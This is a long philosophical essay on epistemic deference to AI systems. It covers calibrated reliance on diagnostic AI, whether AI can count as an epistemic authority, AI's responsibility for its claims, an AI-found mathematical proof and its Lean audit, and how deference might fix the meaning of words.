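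The result depends on the errors being independent, but a doctor and an AI that learned from the same textbooks may well make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI is wrong only when you are wrong too. Then it is always right when you disagree with it, and when you agree, your shared answer is right with probability 0.70/0.80, or 87.5 percent. Agreeing with the AI should then make you slightly *less* confident in its answer than you were before you thought about the question yourself.

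The original example also shows why people shouldn't simply average two experts' confidence. If you knew only that the AI had answered yes, you should be 90 percent confident of yes. If you knew only that you had answered yes yourself, you should be 70 percent confident. If you know both, you should be 95 percent confident, which is higher than either.

Weatherson describes two theorems about deferring to two experts. In 2018 Gallow proved that nobody can follow the basic rule for each of two experts, think the experts might disagree, and plan to adopt a fixed weighted average of their probabilities whenever they do. Snow Zhang later extended the result to any plan to adopt a probability between the experts' two, provided that each expert's probability can take only finitely many values.

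To see the idea behind Zhang's result, suppose that the highest probability either expert ever gives is 90 percent, and that your doctor sometimes gives it. By the basic rule, you should be 90 percent confident when she does. But if the AI sometimes gives a lower probability on those occasions, your plan sometimes puts you below 90 percent and never above it. Your average credence on those occasions would then be less than 90 percent, which breaks the rule. A patient who consults both a doctor and an AI therefore needs to know something about how their mistakes are related, as well as how often each is right.

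The calculation about the disease uses only two success rates and an assumption about errors. It doesn't involve respect or knowledge, so the answer would be the same if a doctor you despised or a trained pigeon with the same success rate replaced the AI. The difficult part is finding out that the success rate is 90 percent. In the lifespan case, the researchers might have to remove the suspected factor from some places and wait to see whether people there lived longer.

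### Whether this is really deference

A critic could object that all of this describes calibrated reliance, which means depending on something exactly as far as its accuracy justifies. Philosophers may call this deference, the critic would say, but the label doesn't help us understand what patients do when they defer to doctors. Dorst and colleagues partly agree. They say that "deference" is just their name for the relation that should hold between a person's opinions and an expert's, and that they are not analysing an everyday notion.

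The formal rules apply far too widely to define the ordinary word "defer". They apply to a thermometer, though saying that you defer to one sounds like a joke. They even apply to a parrot that squawks "fifty-fifty" before every toss of a fair coin. Given that the parrot's probability for heads is 50 percent, yours is 50 percent too, so you satisfy the basic rule. But you are ignoring the parrot and would have been 50 percent confident without it.

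The critic is right about the word "deference", but Cappelen and Dever's doubt is interesting only if an AI's lack of knowledge, or its unfitness for respect, would deprive people of something they get from deferring to a doctor. It wouldn't deprive them of accurate beliefs, because a program with the same record as the doctor gives the patient an equally good reason to believe it. If the critic reserves "deference" for cases involving respect and knowledge, people can rely on the program without deferring to it and end up with the same beliefs, so the critic has to say what else they need.

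Calibrated reliance leaves out some of what is involved in taking someone's word. Suppose a man tells his wife that he was at the office last night, and she replies that 97 percent of his past statements have been true, so she is 97 percent confident. Her credence may be perfect, but he could fairly complain that she isn't taking his word. When people take someone's word, that person becomes answerable to them for its truth. If he lied, he has wronged her, whereas a faulty barometer wrongs nobody. If the technical notion of deference replaced the ordinary one, people would lose an easy way to mark this difference.

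Describing how people arrive at their beliefs would also become harder. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes a strong conception of epistemic deference from a weak one. He argues that only the weak one is appropriate in court, or anywhere else that people can publicly justify relying on experts. Two jurors might be equally confident that a fingerprint matches, even though one followed the expert's explanation and the other dozed through it and accepted the conclusion. A rule about credences can't distinguish between them. It also can't settle whether an expert's verdict should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them.

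The basic rule has a more serious gap for borrowing a meaning, because it only tells people how confident to be in claims they already understand. A forecast of rain is useful to someone who knows what rain is. Researchers who can't grasp the AI's category could still have excellent credences about whether the red light will flash for the next patient, or whether that patient has whatever feature makes it flash. But both claims are about the light, so the researchers could be right about every patient in the hospital and still have only the thin access to the AI's content that "iliadic" gives to Homer's Greek.

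## Whether an AI is an authority or an instrument

A doctor and a diagnostic program with the same track record give a patient equally good reasons to believe them, but many philosophers would call only the doctor an epistemic authority. An epistemic authority is a source that is in a much better position than you on some subject and can help you learn about it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) distinguishes authorities from experts. An expert has to be ahead of most people in the community, while an authority only has to be well ahead of you. For example, a ten-year-old on the school chess team is not an expert but could be an authority for a parent who has just learned the rules.

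If an AI can be an authority, deferring to it may be much like deferring to the doctor. If it is only an instrument, people can still find things out with it, as they do with a thermometer, but perhaps they never take its word for anything.

### What makes something an authority

According to Lange, Alvin Goldman holds that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements. Rico Hauswald requires only that it be in a better position than you and useful to you as a source of knowledge. Doctors meet both standards. The data-mining system with the red light fails Goldman's because it can't give reasons, but it could meet Hauswald's if its record were good enough. GPT-6 Astra can give reasons, but it meets Goldman's standard only if it also has beliefs.

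According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald noticed that people usually defer to authorities but also defer to things that have no beliefs or don't tell anybody anything. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), he therefore proposed, roughly, that an authority is anything whose features are strong enough evidence for a claim that you should believe it. Bell objects that this reduces authority to reliability, since the rings of a tree would then be an authority on the tree's age.

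This is a good objection to Hauswald's wording, but he could easily add that an authority must take in evidence and give verdicts on a range of questions that people would otherwise have to judge for themselves. That would exclude a tree but not a chess engine.

Other philosophers require more of an authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people don't usually treat calculators, maps and clocks as authorities, and that these have no expertise, judgement or responsibility. A chess engine arguably has expertise and judgement, but it isn't responsible for anything. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that an AI can't have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions, because expertise requires understanding.

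### Whether authorities need beliefs

Lange realises that some readers will refuse to call any AI an authority, on the grounds that AI systems have no beliefs and don't intend to communicate. He draws the opposite conclusion in a footnote.

1. Some AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities.
2. These systems have no beliefs.
3. So an epistemic authority doesn't need beliefs.

In Lange's argument, "serve as" can mean two things. A log can serve as a bench for campers without being a bench. If Lange means only that people use AI systems as they use authorities, Goldman can agree and still deny that the systems are authorities. If Lange means that the systems are authorities, the conclusion follows, but Goldman would reject the first premise.

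This doesn't yet show that Lange begs the question. Every counterexample contradicts the definition it targets, and some counterexamples are good. A zoologist who defined swans as white birds couldn't dismiss a black swan by pointing out that it isn't white. But the black swan is convincing because people can recognise a swan by its neck, feet and parents. Lange needs a similar way to recognise authorities. He points out that AI systems already give reliable advice, that some are better placed than human experts, and that they can detect patterns no human could. He adds that users often find their reasoning as hard to follow as laypeople find an expert's. Goldman could accept all these similarities, because none of them bears on whether an authority needs beliefs. So the argument should persuade few people beyond those who already find it obvious that some AI systems are authorities.

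The second premise is also open to question. If interpretationists are right, the most capable language models probably have beliefs, and a model that can also explain its answers would meet Goldman's definition rather than be a counterexample to it. The data-mining system would be a clearer counterexample, but fewer people would find it obvious that its red light is an authority.

It may be more useful to ask what the concept of authority is for. One purpose is to explain why a patient should believe her doctor over her own hunch. The doctor's better position explains this, whether or not it comes with beliefs. Another purpose is to explain whom the patient can question afterwards, and for that, being able to give reasons matters a great deal. Bell suspects that philosophers invented the category for theoretical purposes and that there may be no fact about what an epistemic authority is.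 If so, people can use Hauswald's definition for the first purpose without showing that Goldman's is wrong.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski, in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, argued that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces this idea to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In one of Raz's examples, people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute are supposed to act on the decision rather than weigh it alongside the reasons they already had. Likewise, on Zagzebski's view, a patient who has heard a doctor's diagnosis of her rash should stop weighing what she read online.

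The main argument for this view, which Lange calls the track-record argument, is that overruling an authority that is right more often than you are will usually make things worse. In the earlier example, the AI diagnoses a disease correctly 90 percent of the time and you do so 70 percent of the time. If you followed your own opinion in a fifth of your disagreements, you would be right only 86 percent of the time. Zagzebski's advice therefore seems right about which answer to accept in this example, but wrong about how sure to be of it, because your own opinion should still affect your confidence.

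Lange thinks the standard objections to Zagzebski's view are even stronger for AI. Authorities sometimes miss things that a layperson has noticed, and users impressed by an AI's record may wrongly assume it has considered whatever they know. People can also get stuck with a bad authority, and Lange says AI systems don't display the hesitation and self-doubt that might warn users. Finally, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an AI's unexplained verdict gives up her reasons without getting new ones.

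These objections fit an image classifier better than a chatbot. A chatbot can explain a diagnosis, though the explanation may not describe what produced it. Some chatbots also express doubt. In a post about one of Claude's mathematical results, Anthropic describes the model as sceptical of its finding at first, and suggests this was because it may have learned in training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. The doubt was misplaced, so it would have misled a user who took it as a sign of failure.

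Lange's alternative is to add the AI's verdict to your own reasons. His rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees with it.
- You have reasons of your own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

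In the lifespan case, epidemiologists should hesitate if someone moves the system to a country whose hospitals keep different records, if the light flashes for nearly everyone in poor districts, if an equally good system gives a different result, or if a patient has lied about where she works.

The rule is sensible, but it resembles Zagzebski's view more than Lange suggests. Suppose a radiologist thinks a shadow on a scan is harmless, but a well-tested program classifies the same shadow as cancer. If none of the four situations applies, she should defer under the rule, and her own impression makes no difference. Defenders of Zagzebski's view can also allow people to stop deferring when they have evidence against the source. To distinguish the two views, Lange needs to let the radiologist's impression lower her confidence that the shadow is cancer, so that she might, for example, order a biopsy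 before surgery.

The disagreement matters less for borrowing a word like "gloobish". People who can't grasp the factor have few reasons of their own for judging what has it, so there is little for the AI's judgment to replace or add to.

### The comparison with human experts

Patients usually can't follow their doctors' reasoning, but they are right to defer anyway. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, uses this relationship as a blueprint for deferring to AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. According to Bell, Ross starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Hardwig set for deferring to an expert. The layperson hasn't done the reasoning, isn't able to do it, and can't assess the evidence or see how it supports the expert's conclusion. In Ross's version for AI, neither people nor a more transparent model has done the task on the scale required, no transparent model could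 practically do it, and the opaque model can't be explained in the time available. These are minimum conditions, so meeting them doesn't by itself justify deferring.

In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Éloïse Boisseau (2026) rejects comparisons of this sort, arguing that experts and AI systems being somewhat opaque doesn't make both of them "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts. In a talk called *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also complains that people unscrupulously present AI systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". Nobody advertises a thermometer as diagnosing fever, even though someone who sees a reading of 39 degrees has little left to do to reach that diagnosis.

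Majszak and Sartori reply that the comparison was meant to show that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They argue that Boisseau's objections therefore fail, and that the same thing can be both an instrument and an expert.

Boisseau is right that opacity is no reason to trust something, since an astrologer's calculations are also opaque to most clients. Patients trust doctors because of their training and results, and because other doctors can catch their mistakes. Someone defending the comparison can still argue that opacity doesn't rule trust out, but they then have to find grounds for trusting an AI comparable to a doctor's training and colleagues. Testing is the obvious candidate. *Of Opaque Oracles* discusses AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It argues that scientists can rely on an opaque program without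 trusting it as they trust a colleague, provided that trustworthy researchers have established its reliability.

Majszak and Sartori's claim that something can be both an instrument and an expert also becomes more plausible if you start with instruments. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, points out that a traditional instrument applies a fixed rule that people derived from physics. The makers of a mercury thermometer know why the column rises. A learned instrument gets its rule from training data, often without any physical model, and so does some of the inference that scientists used to do after measuring. Žliobaitė concludes that such instruments blur the boundary with agents, even though they have no intentions or understanding. The data-mining system is like this. Its light looks like a thermometer's reading, but nobody has a theory that connects a flock of birds and a high-pressure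 system to the light.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, adopt the view that doctors' authority comes from the scientific method behind their practice. They argue that medical AI uses a different method, which finds statistically accurate correlations, while medicine also looks for causes with an empirical basis. As long as AI works this way, they say, it can't be an authority in medicine and should be treated as one of doctors' tools.

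How much this matters depends on the question. A program can tell malignant tumours from benign ones without information about what caused them, but causes matter when choosing a treatment. People with yellow-stained fingers get more lung cancer, but scrubbing their fingers won't lower their risk. If the red light detects something like stained fingers, a health ministry could spend years removing it without saving anyone. Kerasidou and Kerasidou's objection is therefore quite serious in the lifespan case, at least until a trial shows that removing the factor lengthens lives. After that, it would be odd to keep rejecting the system's verdicts because of the method that produced them.

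Bell offers a way to compare an AI with an expert without claiming that it is one. Most philosophers think that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which Bell presumes current AI systems lack. He therefore suggests treating an AI *as if* it were a human testifier and seeing which conclusions carry over. His test for this comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. The AI and the human must share observable features, those features must give the human the property of interest, and there must be no known difference that would stop the AI from having it too.

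Suppose you have to choose between two AI systems on a subject you know nothing about. You can imagine that they are human experts, in which case you would consider their past records, what others in the field think and whether they had something to gain. These all seem relevant to AI systems too, so you can judge the systems the same way. You can also adjust the imagined human to resemble the system. To think about a chatbot that talks to patients in a flat manner, Bell imagines a nurse who lacks normal emotional responses. Imagining a human helps less with questions about how a system works inside, such as how its training affects the reliability of its answers.

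Bell's approach avoids many arguments about words, but it depends on knowing which differences matter. Bell lists several human features that have no counterpart in an AI, including sincerity and being someone others can resent. He doesn't think these affect whether it is correct to defer to an expert, though some philosophers of testimony would disagree.

### Answering for a claim

Suppose you tell a friend that the last train leaves at 11.40, and your friend objects that the timetable changed on Monday. If a clerk at the station told you the time, you can refer your friend to the clerk. But if you inferred it from watching people run for the platform, you have to defend the inference yourself.

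Richard Moran, in *The Exchange of Words* (2018), thinks that when the clerk told you the time, he gave you his assurance as well as evidence, and took responsibility for the time being right. According to Benjamin McMyler's *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* (2011), when you believe a speaker, you share with him the work of justifying your belief, and you are entitled to pass some challenges back to him. These accounts suggest a different argument against deferring to AI.

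1. To defer to a speaker is to believe the speaker in a way that entitles you to pass challenges back.
2. You are entitled to do that only if the speaker is responsible for the claim.
3. An AI is not responsible for its outputs.
4. So nobody can defer to an AI, although people can treat its outputs as evidence.

This argument is better than Cappelen and Dever's in one respect. People can defer to a charlatan because deferring only requires them to *think* he knows more. But they can't acquire an entitlement just by thinking they have it. Someone who believes a chatbot is responsible for its answers may wrongly feel entitled to pass challenges back to it.

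It also explains what people could lose by replacing a doctor with an equally accurate program. A patient's beliefs about her rash would be just as accurate, but if her sister asked why it wasn't an allergy, there might be nobody obliged to explain.

The first premise uses "deference" more narrowly than people ordinarily do. A chess commentator who says "I'll defer to the engine" doesn't imply that the engine owes anybody an explanation. People also don't always believe experts in the way Moran and McMyler describe. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. A juror who knows that a fingerprint examiner is nearly always right might treat the examiner's verdict simply as strong evidence.

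Books by dead authors are less of a problem than they may seem, because being responsible for a book doesn't depend on still being able to answer questions about it. A dead physicist can't answer a student's questions, but did take responsibility for the textbook by publishing it.

The third premise has support from philosophers of science. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) explains the common view that scientists who depend on work they can't check must trust each other. On this view, trust is possible only between agents who can be held to account, so scientists can't trust an AI in this way. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also claims that generative systems contain nothing that could test, withdraw or defend a claim.

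That last claim is hard to accept as it stands. Chatbots often defend and withdraw claims, and in the experiments by Sokol and colleagues they withdrew true ones too easily. Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it reached the mathematical result it had doubted, and Claude later revised its paper for clarity. A human author who did this would be answering for the paper in one ordinary sense.

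But being responsible also means being open to blame. A clerk who carelessly gives out wrong times can feel ashamed, apologise, lose passengers' trust or lose his job. Probably nothing similar is true of Claude. Its developers can retrain it after a mistake, but retraining, like repairing a car, doesn't seem to be a way of holding it responsible. So an AI may be able to do the explaining that goes with responsibility without being a proper target of blame, and McMyler's entitlement seems to involve both explaining and being open to blame.

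Developers can be liable for harm their AI system causes without vouching for its claims. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the patient can complain to the company or sue it. But the maker of a thermometer is responsible for its accuracy and still hasn't told anybody that your son has a fever. Developers also can't always answer people who challenge a particular claim. The programmers of the data-mining system could say how they had tested it, but not why a particular bird has the factor. Žliobaitė adds that the specialists in methods who build learned instruments often aren't experts on what those instruments measure, while the scientists who use them often can't see the training data.

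Developers could go further and adopt an output as their own. A newspaper editor who publishes a reporter's story becomes answerable for it. An AI company could check a particular result and announce that it is true, and then people could defer to the company. This is practical for an important discovery, but not for a popular chatbot's daily answers, most of which no employee reads.

A less demanding arrangement is also possible, and it fits AlphaFold2. If someone challenges the program's reliability, a biologist can refer them to the researchers who tested it. She defers to those researchers about the program and treats its output as evidence about the protein. Nobody has vouched for the result for that particular protein, so she has to take responsibility for her own conclusion. Scientists have long worked this way with telescopes and blood tests. If this is all that people can do with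 an AI, they lose a convenience, and perhaps a kind of relationship, but they can still learn a great deal.

### The invariant subspace problem

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a paper on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about linear operators, which move the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, when you rotate a ball around an axis, every point on the axis stays on it. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

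The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. In *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, Antipov (2026) contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research. An internal Claude model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a program can check every step.

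*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent check of the Lean version. The auditors rebuilt it from scratch and ran it through three kernels, the programs that check proofs, each written in a different programming language. All three accepted the proof, which contained no unproved placeholders and used only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

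The auditors also unpacked the formal definitions to see which theorem the kernels had accepted. This was necessary because a kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians had been asking about. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces, so a correct proof about the wrong kind of space would have added nothing new. The auditors found that the statement did concern Hilbert spaces.

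Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports one that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anthropic's proof used version 4.34.1, which was released after the patch. Running several kernels also gives some protection against undiscovered bugs.

Who people defer to when they accept the result depends on how they came to accept it. A specialist who reads the five pages and follows every step doesn't need to defer to anybody about the argument. The model has given her reasoning she understands, much as a friend might point out that a mountain bike is wrong for a flat ride to work, and she can now defend the result herself.

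A mathematician from another field might believe the theorem because the kernels accepted the proof. She relies on them for the validity of the steps, and defers to the auditors, or to Anthropic's researchers, about whether the formal statement is the right one. Saying that she defers to the kernels sounds slightly odd, since they apply fixed rules that leave nothing to judge. The word "defer" would fit better for a referee who was sure he had found a gap but gave up the objection when the proof passed. Either way, the mathematician can take challenges about the definitions to the auditors and challenges about the software to Lean's developers.

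Somebody who reads about the result over breakfast probably defers to a journalist, who was deferring to Anthropic or to other mathematicians.

None of these people has to trust the model. If a much less capable program had found the same five pages by chance, the steps would be just as valid and the kernels would still accept them. The model's record therefore adds very little to the reasons for believing the proof. This makes the case a poor precedent for "gloobish", because the data-mining system has produced no argument for anyone to read, and no kernel can check that the light is flashing for the right birds.

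A reader could take the model's word in other cases, for instance by believing Claude's announcement that it had a proof before seeing the proof. Lange's rule might even recommend this if the model had a long record of similar announcements that turned out to be true. Mathematicians would still want the proof, partly because they want to know *why* the theorem holds.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean to verify it. Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 17 months, so nearly everyone has to rely on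 the checker's result instead. But Alpöge made the announcement in his own name, so readers who doubt the result can write to him.

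## How deference could fix what a word means

Suppose you overhear a drunk man on a night bus complaining that someone called Doreen stole his van. You don't respect him or believe his story. When you get home, you say, "I bet Doreen never touched that van." You have talked about Doreen, even though you have never met her and know her name only from him.

So people can borrow a word from someone without believing anything that person says. Cappelen and Dever likewise want "gloobish" to mean what the data-mining system's signal means, whether or not people believe the system about which patients have the factor. Their doubt about respect and knowledge is a problem for this plan only if borrowing a *meaning* requires either.

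### Gold, arthritis and Napoleon

Externalism is the view that what people mean depends partly on facts outside their minds, such as a word's history or how other people use it. Hilary Putnam, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke popularized the view in the 1970s. The idea that people borrow meanings by deferring comes from a common reading of their examples.

In one of Putnam's examples, most people who buy a gold wedding ring couldn't tell gold from a good imitation, but they can rely on somebody who can. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but if he had pointed at a beech and said "That's an elm", he would have been wrong. His word "elm" applied only to elms, even though nothing he knew distinguished them from beeches. He also thought that communities expect speakers to know more for some words than for others. English speakers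 have to know what a tiger looks like, but not an elm.

In 1979 Burge described a man who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagined a community whose doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other ailments, including the one in the man's thigh. There the man has the same body and life and says the same sentence to his doctor, but he is right. He also isn't talking about arthritis, because the word doesn't mean arthritis in that community. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word, so what the man says and thinks must depend partly on them.

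In Kripke's chains of use, people who learn a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you don't have this intention, and the name refers to the aardvark when you use it that way.

Philosophers usually call this kind of borrowing semantic deference, but in Cappelen and Dever's terms it is metasemantic deference.

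### Believing the teacher and borrowing from the experts

A synecdoche is a figure of speech in which a part stands for a whole, as in "all hands on deck". In *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023) discuss a student who hears from a teacher that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. The student repeats the claim, knowing only that a synecdoche is some figure of speech. If Cicero's prose were full of other figures of speech but had few synecdoches, the claim would be false, so the student's vague idea doesn't settle what the word means.

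De Brabanter and Leclercq think that the student defers to the teacher only about Cicero. In their view, both the student and the teacher defer to the best experts in rhetoric for the meaning of "synecdoche", so the teacher's idea of the word doesn't settle what it means.

Woodfield (2000), in *Reference and deference*, gives a good reason to distinguish the two. Suppose the teacher confuses synecdoche with metonymy, a wider category that includes calling the monarch "the crown". The student, Alf, repeats to a linguist the teacher's claim that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. The linguist replies that very few of Cicero's figures of speech are synecdoches, and Alf accepts this. If Alf's word had the teacher's meaning, he would have meant that the prose is full of metonymies, and the linguist's reply would have been about something else. But Alf and the linguist seem to have disagreed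 about a single question, and Alf changed his mind about it.

Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, imagines a doctor who is good at recognising arthritis but has many false beliefs about it. A patient can take his word that she has arthritis without meaning by "arthritis" whatever his false beliefs imply, because she is trying to use the word as it is used in medicine.

People already use diagnostic programs this way. They may believe a program about who has arthritis, while the medical profession settles what "arthritis" means. In the lifespan case no profession does this, so the system would have to do the jobs of both Alf's teacher and the experts in rhetoric.

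De Brabanter and Leclercq also point out that people let different things settle the meanings of different words. An expert definition settles the meaning of "arthritis". The way the whole community talks settles the meaning of "game", which has no agreed definition. The nature of the substance itself settles the meaning of "water". Today's chemists only stand in for it, and better chemists could overrule them.

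Researchers would presumably want "gloobish" to be like "water". Suppose a loose wire makes the red light flash at a healthy robin. If the researchers find the fault and say that the robin wasn't gloobish after all, they are using the word for the factor, but if they insist that it was gloobish because the light flashed, they are using the word for the light. De Brabanter and Leclercq believe that such attitudes can be studied empirically, so it should be possible to find out which way a community uses the word. If the community uses it for the factor, the system's authority over the word is provisional, and a better detector could later replace the system.

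### Whether the source has to know anything

Kripke's condition is that the hearer must intend to keep the reference of a name. The hearer can do that without respecting the source or thinking that it knows much about the name's bearer. The source may not even have a mind. If an automated airport announcement calls Mr Okafor to gate 12, everyone in the lounge can wonder what has happened to Mr Okafor. But an employee typed in his name, and the machine only passed it on. The example therefore shows only that a source in the middle of a chain can pass on a name's reference without knowing anything about its bearer, whereas the data-mining system would be where the meaning comes from.

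The case for requiring knowledge is stronger for words like "arthritis". On what Thuns calls the standard account, people defer to other speakers about such words because those speakers understand them better.

Derek Ball, in *Metasemantic Ethics*, tests this idea with an imaginary conspiracy. The International Association of Experts in Arthritis resolves to apply "arthritis" to a range of diseases of the joints, bones and muscles, to increase profits at its members' clinics. Patients trust their doctors and follow the new usage. On the view Ball calls power metasemantics, the plan works, because a word's meaning is settled by whoever can convince others to use it their way. On virtue metasemantics, those people also need a good epistemic position, such as knowledge or understanding, and the new usage has to result from it. The conspirators understand arthritis, but their new usage results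 from greed, so on this view the plan fails.

If the conspirators eventually change how everyone uses "arthritis", including in textbooks, then the word's meaning has changed on almost any theory. The two views differ on whether the doctors' usage can settle what patients mean before that happens. Ball doubts that examples can decide between the views, because both give the same result in the standard examples and people have no firm opinion about cases like the conspiracy. He also warns against rejecting power metasemantics just because it would be unpleasant if conspirators could change what we mean.

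Some philosophers think something like this happens often. Jeff Engelhardt (2019) complains that nearly all social theories of meaning idealise the social facts they rely on. In a later paper, Engelhardt and colleagues describe recent work arguing that people often defer to "demagogues and charlatans" instead of experts about what words mean. Anderson (2020) argues in *Linguistic Hijacking* that dominant groups have co-opted the word "racist", and that rival networks of people who defer to one another now support competing meanings for it.

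Such cases are hard to tell from ordinary false belief. Suppose a charlatan sells foot baths that supposedly draw "toxins" out through the soles. His customers may mean by "toxin" what toxicologists mean and have false beliefs about toxins, like Burge's patient, who thought he had arthritis in his thigh. Or they may now mean whatever the salesman means. Burge's patient accepted a doctor's correction. If the customers would ignore every toxicologist and listen only to the salesman, it is more plausible that they no longer mean by "toxin" what toxicologists mean.

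Engelhardt and colleagues consider three ways experts might still determine what a word means, but raise doubts about all of them. First, words may tend to refer to the most natural nearby category, regardless of whom people defer to. Second, what people would say after careful reflection may matter more than what they say now. Third, later usage may help determine what a word means today.

If power metasemantics is right, an AI can settle what a word means by being persuasive, even if it knows nothing. Virtue metasemantics is stricter in one way than Cappelen and Dever's doubt, because the source must be in a good epistemic position, whatever people think of it. But Ball doesn't say this requires knowledge. A long record of accurate results might be enough, and the data-mining system could have one.

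Neither view requires respect. The charlatan's customers presumably respect him, so the man on the bus is better evidence that respect is unnecessary.

### Sharing a meaning without deferring

Cappelen has argued elsewhere that sharing a meaning doesn't require deference. In *Reference Without Deference*, he and Deutsch point out that neither Putnam's essay on meaning nor Burge's paper on arthritis contains the word "deference". They read Putnam as saying only that people may need help to find out whether something is gold, which isn't a claim about what "gold" means. Burge, they argue, simply stipulates that "arthritis" has a different meaning in the other community, and he could have made the same point with the name of a doorman in Hoboken, about whom there are no experts.

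They also find it hard to say who the experts would be. A rheumatologist who speaks only Mandarin may never have heard the English word "arthritis", and a linguist who has studied the word may know nothing about the disease. The natural answer is English-speaking doctors who use "arthritis" correctly. But the word must already have a correct use before anyone can identify those doctors, so they can't be what makes that use correct.

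Cappelen and Deutsch then describe people who don't defer to experts but still mean what everybody else means. Someone might think religious gurus are the experts on arthritis and defer to them. Someone else might regard experts as part of a repressive social system and refuse to defer to them on principle. Both still mean arthritis when they complain about their arthritis. Some subjects, such as tallness, have no experts, but people talk about them without difficulty. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation. If the plane had crashed, people on the ground would still have been able to use the word "quotation".

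Their main example against Kripke's condition is Alfred the Anarchist. Alfred asks his neighbour about the noise at night, and the neighbour explains that he has a newborn called Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and defers to nobody, so he has trained himself never to intend to use a name the way the person he learned it from does. When he later says, "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much," he still seems to be talking about the baby.

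The aardvark example doesn't show that Alfred needs the intention to keep the reference. Deciding to rename something may break a chain, but it doesn't follow that the chain holds only if everyone intends to continue it. Kripke also discussed "Madagascar", a name that Europeans transferred to the island by mistake. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that Marco Polo was confused about what the local people were referring to and wasn't trying to change anything. So he apparently intended to keep the reference, and it changed anyway.

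Deferring isn't sufficient either. Suppose Bob uses the word "dog" to mean cats. Max wants to mean by "dog" whatever Bob means by it, and says "I own a dog". Max hasn't said that he owns a cat, even if Bob knows far more than Max about both animals.

If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, the doubt about respect and knowledge no longer blocks the plan for "gloobish", because people may be able to share an AI's meanings in some other way even if nobody can defer to it. But on their view, Max can't get Bob's meaning just by deferring to him, so researchers can't rely on the simplest version of the plan, in which "gloobish" means P as soon as they have taken the right attitude to the red light.

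### Giving a meaning to a new word

Max's difficulty is partly that "dog" already has a meaning, which he can't change on his own, whereas "gloobish" doesn't have one yet. Cappelen and Deutsch accept that people can introduce new words, as Alpha's parents did when they named her. Ball mentions the common view that people can stipulate what their own words will mean. So the example of "dog" leaves open whether deferring can give a new word a meaning.

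François Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, has a theory of how it could. He distinguishes a word's content from its character, which is the rule that determines the content in each situation. When you and a friend both say "I", the rule is the same, namely that the word refers to the speaker. The contents differ, because one of you refers to you and the other to your friend. Recanati writes a borrowed concept as

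R<sub>x</sub>(σ),

where σ is the borrowed word and x is the person or community to borrow it from. Its character is roughly "whatever x means by σ". Its content is just the content that σ has for x. A patient who has no idea what arthritis is can therefore believe that she has arthritis. The doctor comes into the rule that gives her concept its content, but her belief is about arthritis and not about the doctor.

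In the same way, researchers could adopt the word "gloobish" with the rule that it means whatever the system's signal means. If the signal means P, "gloobish" would simply mean P, as Cappelen and Dever want. On Recanati's theory, this result may be almost as easy to get as semantic deference, provided that the signal means something.

But fixing a meaning this way would then be almost as easy. People could use the same rule to make "iliadic" mean what Homer's opening words mean, and still have no idea what they were saying. So Cappelen and Dever's complaint about thin access seems to concern what speakers can do with a word more than how the word gets its meaning. Putnam thought that speakers need to know very little to use "elm". If a community treated "gloobish" the same way, most people could use it without understanding much, but somebody would have to understand it better, as botanists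 do with "elm", and that may be only the machine.

### The case for keeping deference

Someone who thinks that sharing a meaning does require deference could say that Alfred defers without admitting it, since deferring is a matter of what people do. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that Alfred will refuse to do anything that might be said to count as deferring.

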